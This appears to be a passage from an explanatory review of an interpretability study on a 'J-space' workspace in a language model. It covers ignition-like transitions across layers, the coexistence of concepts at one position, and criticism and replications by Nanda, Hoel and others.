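The researchers increased α from 0 (pure B) to 1 (pure A) for sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from its pure B value to its pure A value. In the early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the B end until α reached a threshold, then jumped close to the A end.

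With the blend that was most ambiguous on average, activations in the early layers were mostly near the midpoint between A and B. By halfway through the network, the part inside the J-space was close to A in some sentences and close to B in others, with little in between. The part outside the J-space split the same way some layers later. The main measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at this depth. The change is gradual, since the range of α over which the activation switched narrowed steadily between about layers 21 and 42.

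This looks like competition between two features that start out active together. It happens well before the model settles on an answer, and it is between two readings of a word, as in the idea that neighbouring layers remove unsuitable meanings. But the experiment doesn't identify a mechanism. One country's features might suppress the other's, or each layer might amplify whichever is slightly stronger, without any feature acting directly on another. The input is also artificial, since no word in real text is half France and half China.

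Another experiment shows that features in the J-space can coexist. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both were readable at the same position nearly as often as chance would predict. Where one was readable, the other was too in 46 per cent of cases, against 53 per cent in a comparison across separate prompts. When the model had to think about fruit and also work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the answer shared a position in only 9 per cent of cases, against 29 per cent in the comparison. The answer was also readable somewhere in only 72 per cent of responses, instead of 95 per cent.

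Keeping two ideas active takes little of the model's capacity, but a calculation seems to need a position mostly to itself. If this holds more widely, silent reasoning is limited by the number of positions as well as the number of layers. That would also help explain why filler tokens, which add positions, improve direct answers to hard problems.

Dehaene and Naccache first wrote that the paper had not demonstrated ignition. After Anthropic added the blended inputs, they described the transition as quick and all-or-none, but kept the heading saying ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They would like a test with images of gradually increasing contrast. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, accepts the transitions as ignition-like but stresses that they occur only within a single forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether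 the competition they observed is as sharp as the brain's.

### What the lens misses and what it builds in

A task may survive an ablation because it doesn't need the J-space or because the ablation failed to remove what the task needs, so the tasks that collapsed are safer evidence than the ones that survived. Nanda believes models do have this kind of working memory but considers the J-lens a rough way to reach it. He expects its errors to matter more in interventions than in reading, since deleting a J-lens vector removes only part of a concept. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name. It shows "blackmail" as "black", and the researchers needed a different method to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven.

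The lens may also pick out some kinds of feature more readily than others. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive that it more readily picks out what they call coherent features, which behave like the directions in which a small disturbance grows most as it passes through a system. They say this explains earlier results with the lens, but take no position on whether such features must belong to a global workspace.

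Erik Hoel, who studies theories of consciousness, makes the most hostile criticism in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. The J-lens finds representations by their effect on what the model says, so he is not surprised that the model can report them. He thinks most of the other properties follow from this too. "Ignition" may just be the point at which a model commits to one interpretation of an unclear input, and "broadcast" may mean only that later layers tend to use information that is close to being said. Hoel thinks it is trivial to equate consciousness with what a system can report, because such a theory can never be wrong about the reports.

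Hoel's objection is a serious one to drawing conclusions about consciousness, but it is weaker against the experiments on reasoning. The vector for "ant" comes from its average effect on saying words like "ant". That definition doesn't guarantee that inserting the vector will make a model say 6, or that a swap will change the name of a language without affecting the writing. Hoel also allows that being able to report information may help with multi-step reasoning. His argument does apply to the fourteen tasks, because directions chosen for their effect on speech should matter most for tasks that require composing text.

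Hoel also doubts that the workspace has clear boundaries. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors form three blocks of layers with similar geometry, and the middle block, from about layer 38 to layer 92, is the supposed workspace. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they drew the upper boundary partly after the fact and that the transition is more gradual in some models. Hoel points to someone else's analysis of open models in which the three blocks don't appear, though he says he doesn't want to rely on it too heavily. Nanda found somewhat similar but less distinct blocks in Qwen 3.6 27B, with four or five overlapping bands instead of three.

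Nanda's team had more success with other parts of the paper. They could read and swap intermediate concepts in multilingual questions, and they reproduced the results on misspelled words. Swaps also had a weak effect on which item the model said it was thinking of. The team built their lens from just 25 passages. Others have since tried the method on more models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses 200 examples to build a lens for Qwen3-8B, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that reuse their layers. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing workspace claims causally. Nanda does not list the fourteen-task ablation among the replicated experiments, so the evidence for which tasks survive and which collapse still comes only from Anthropic's own models.
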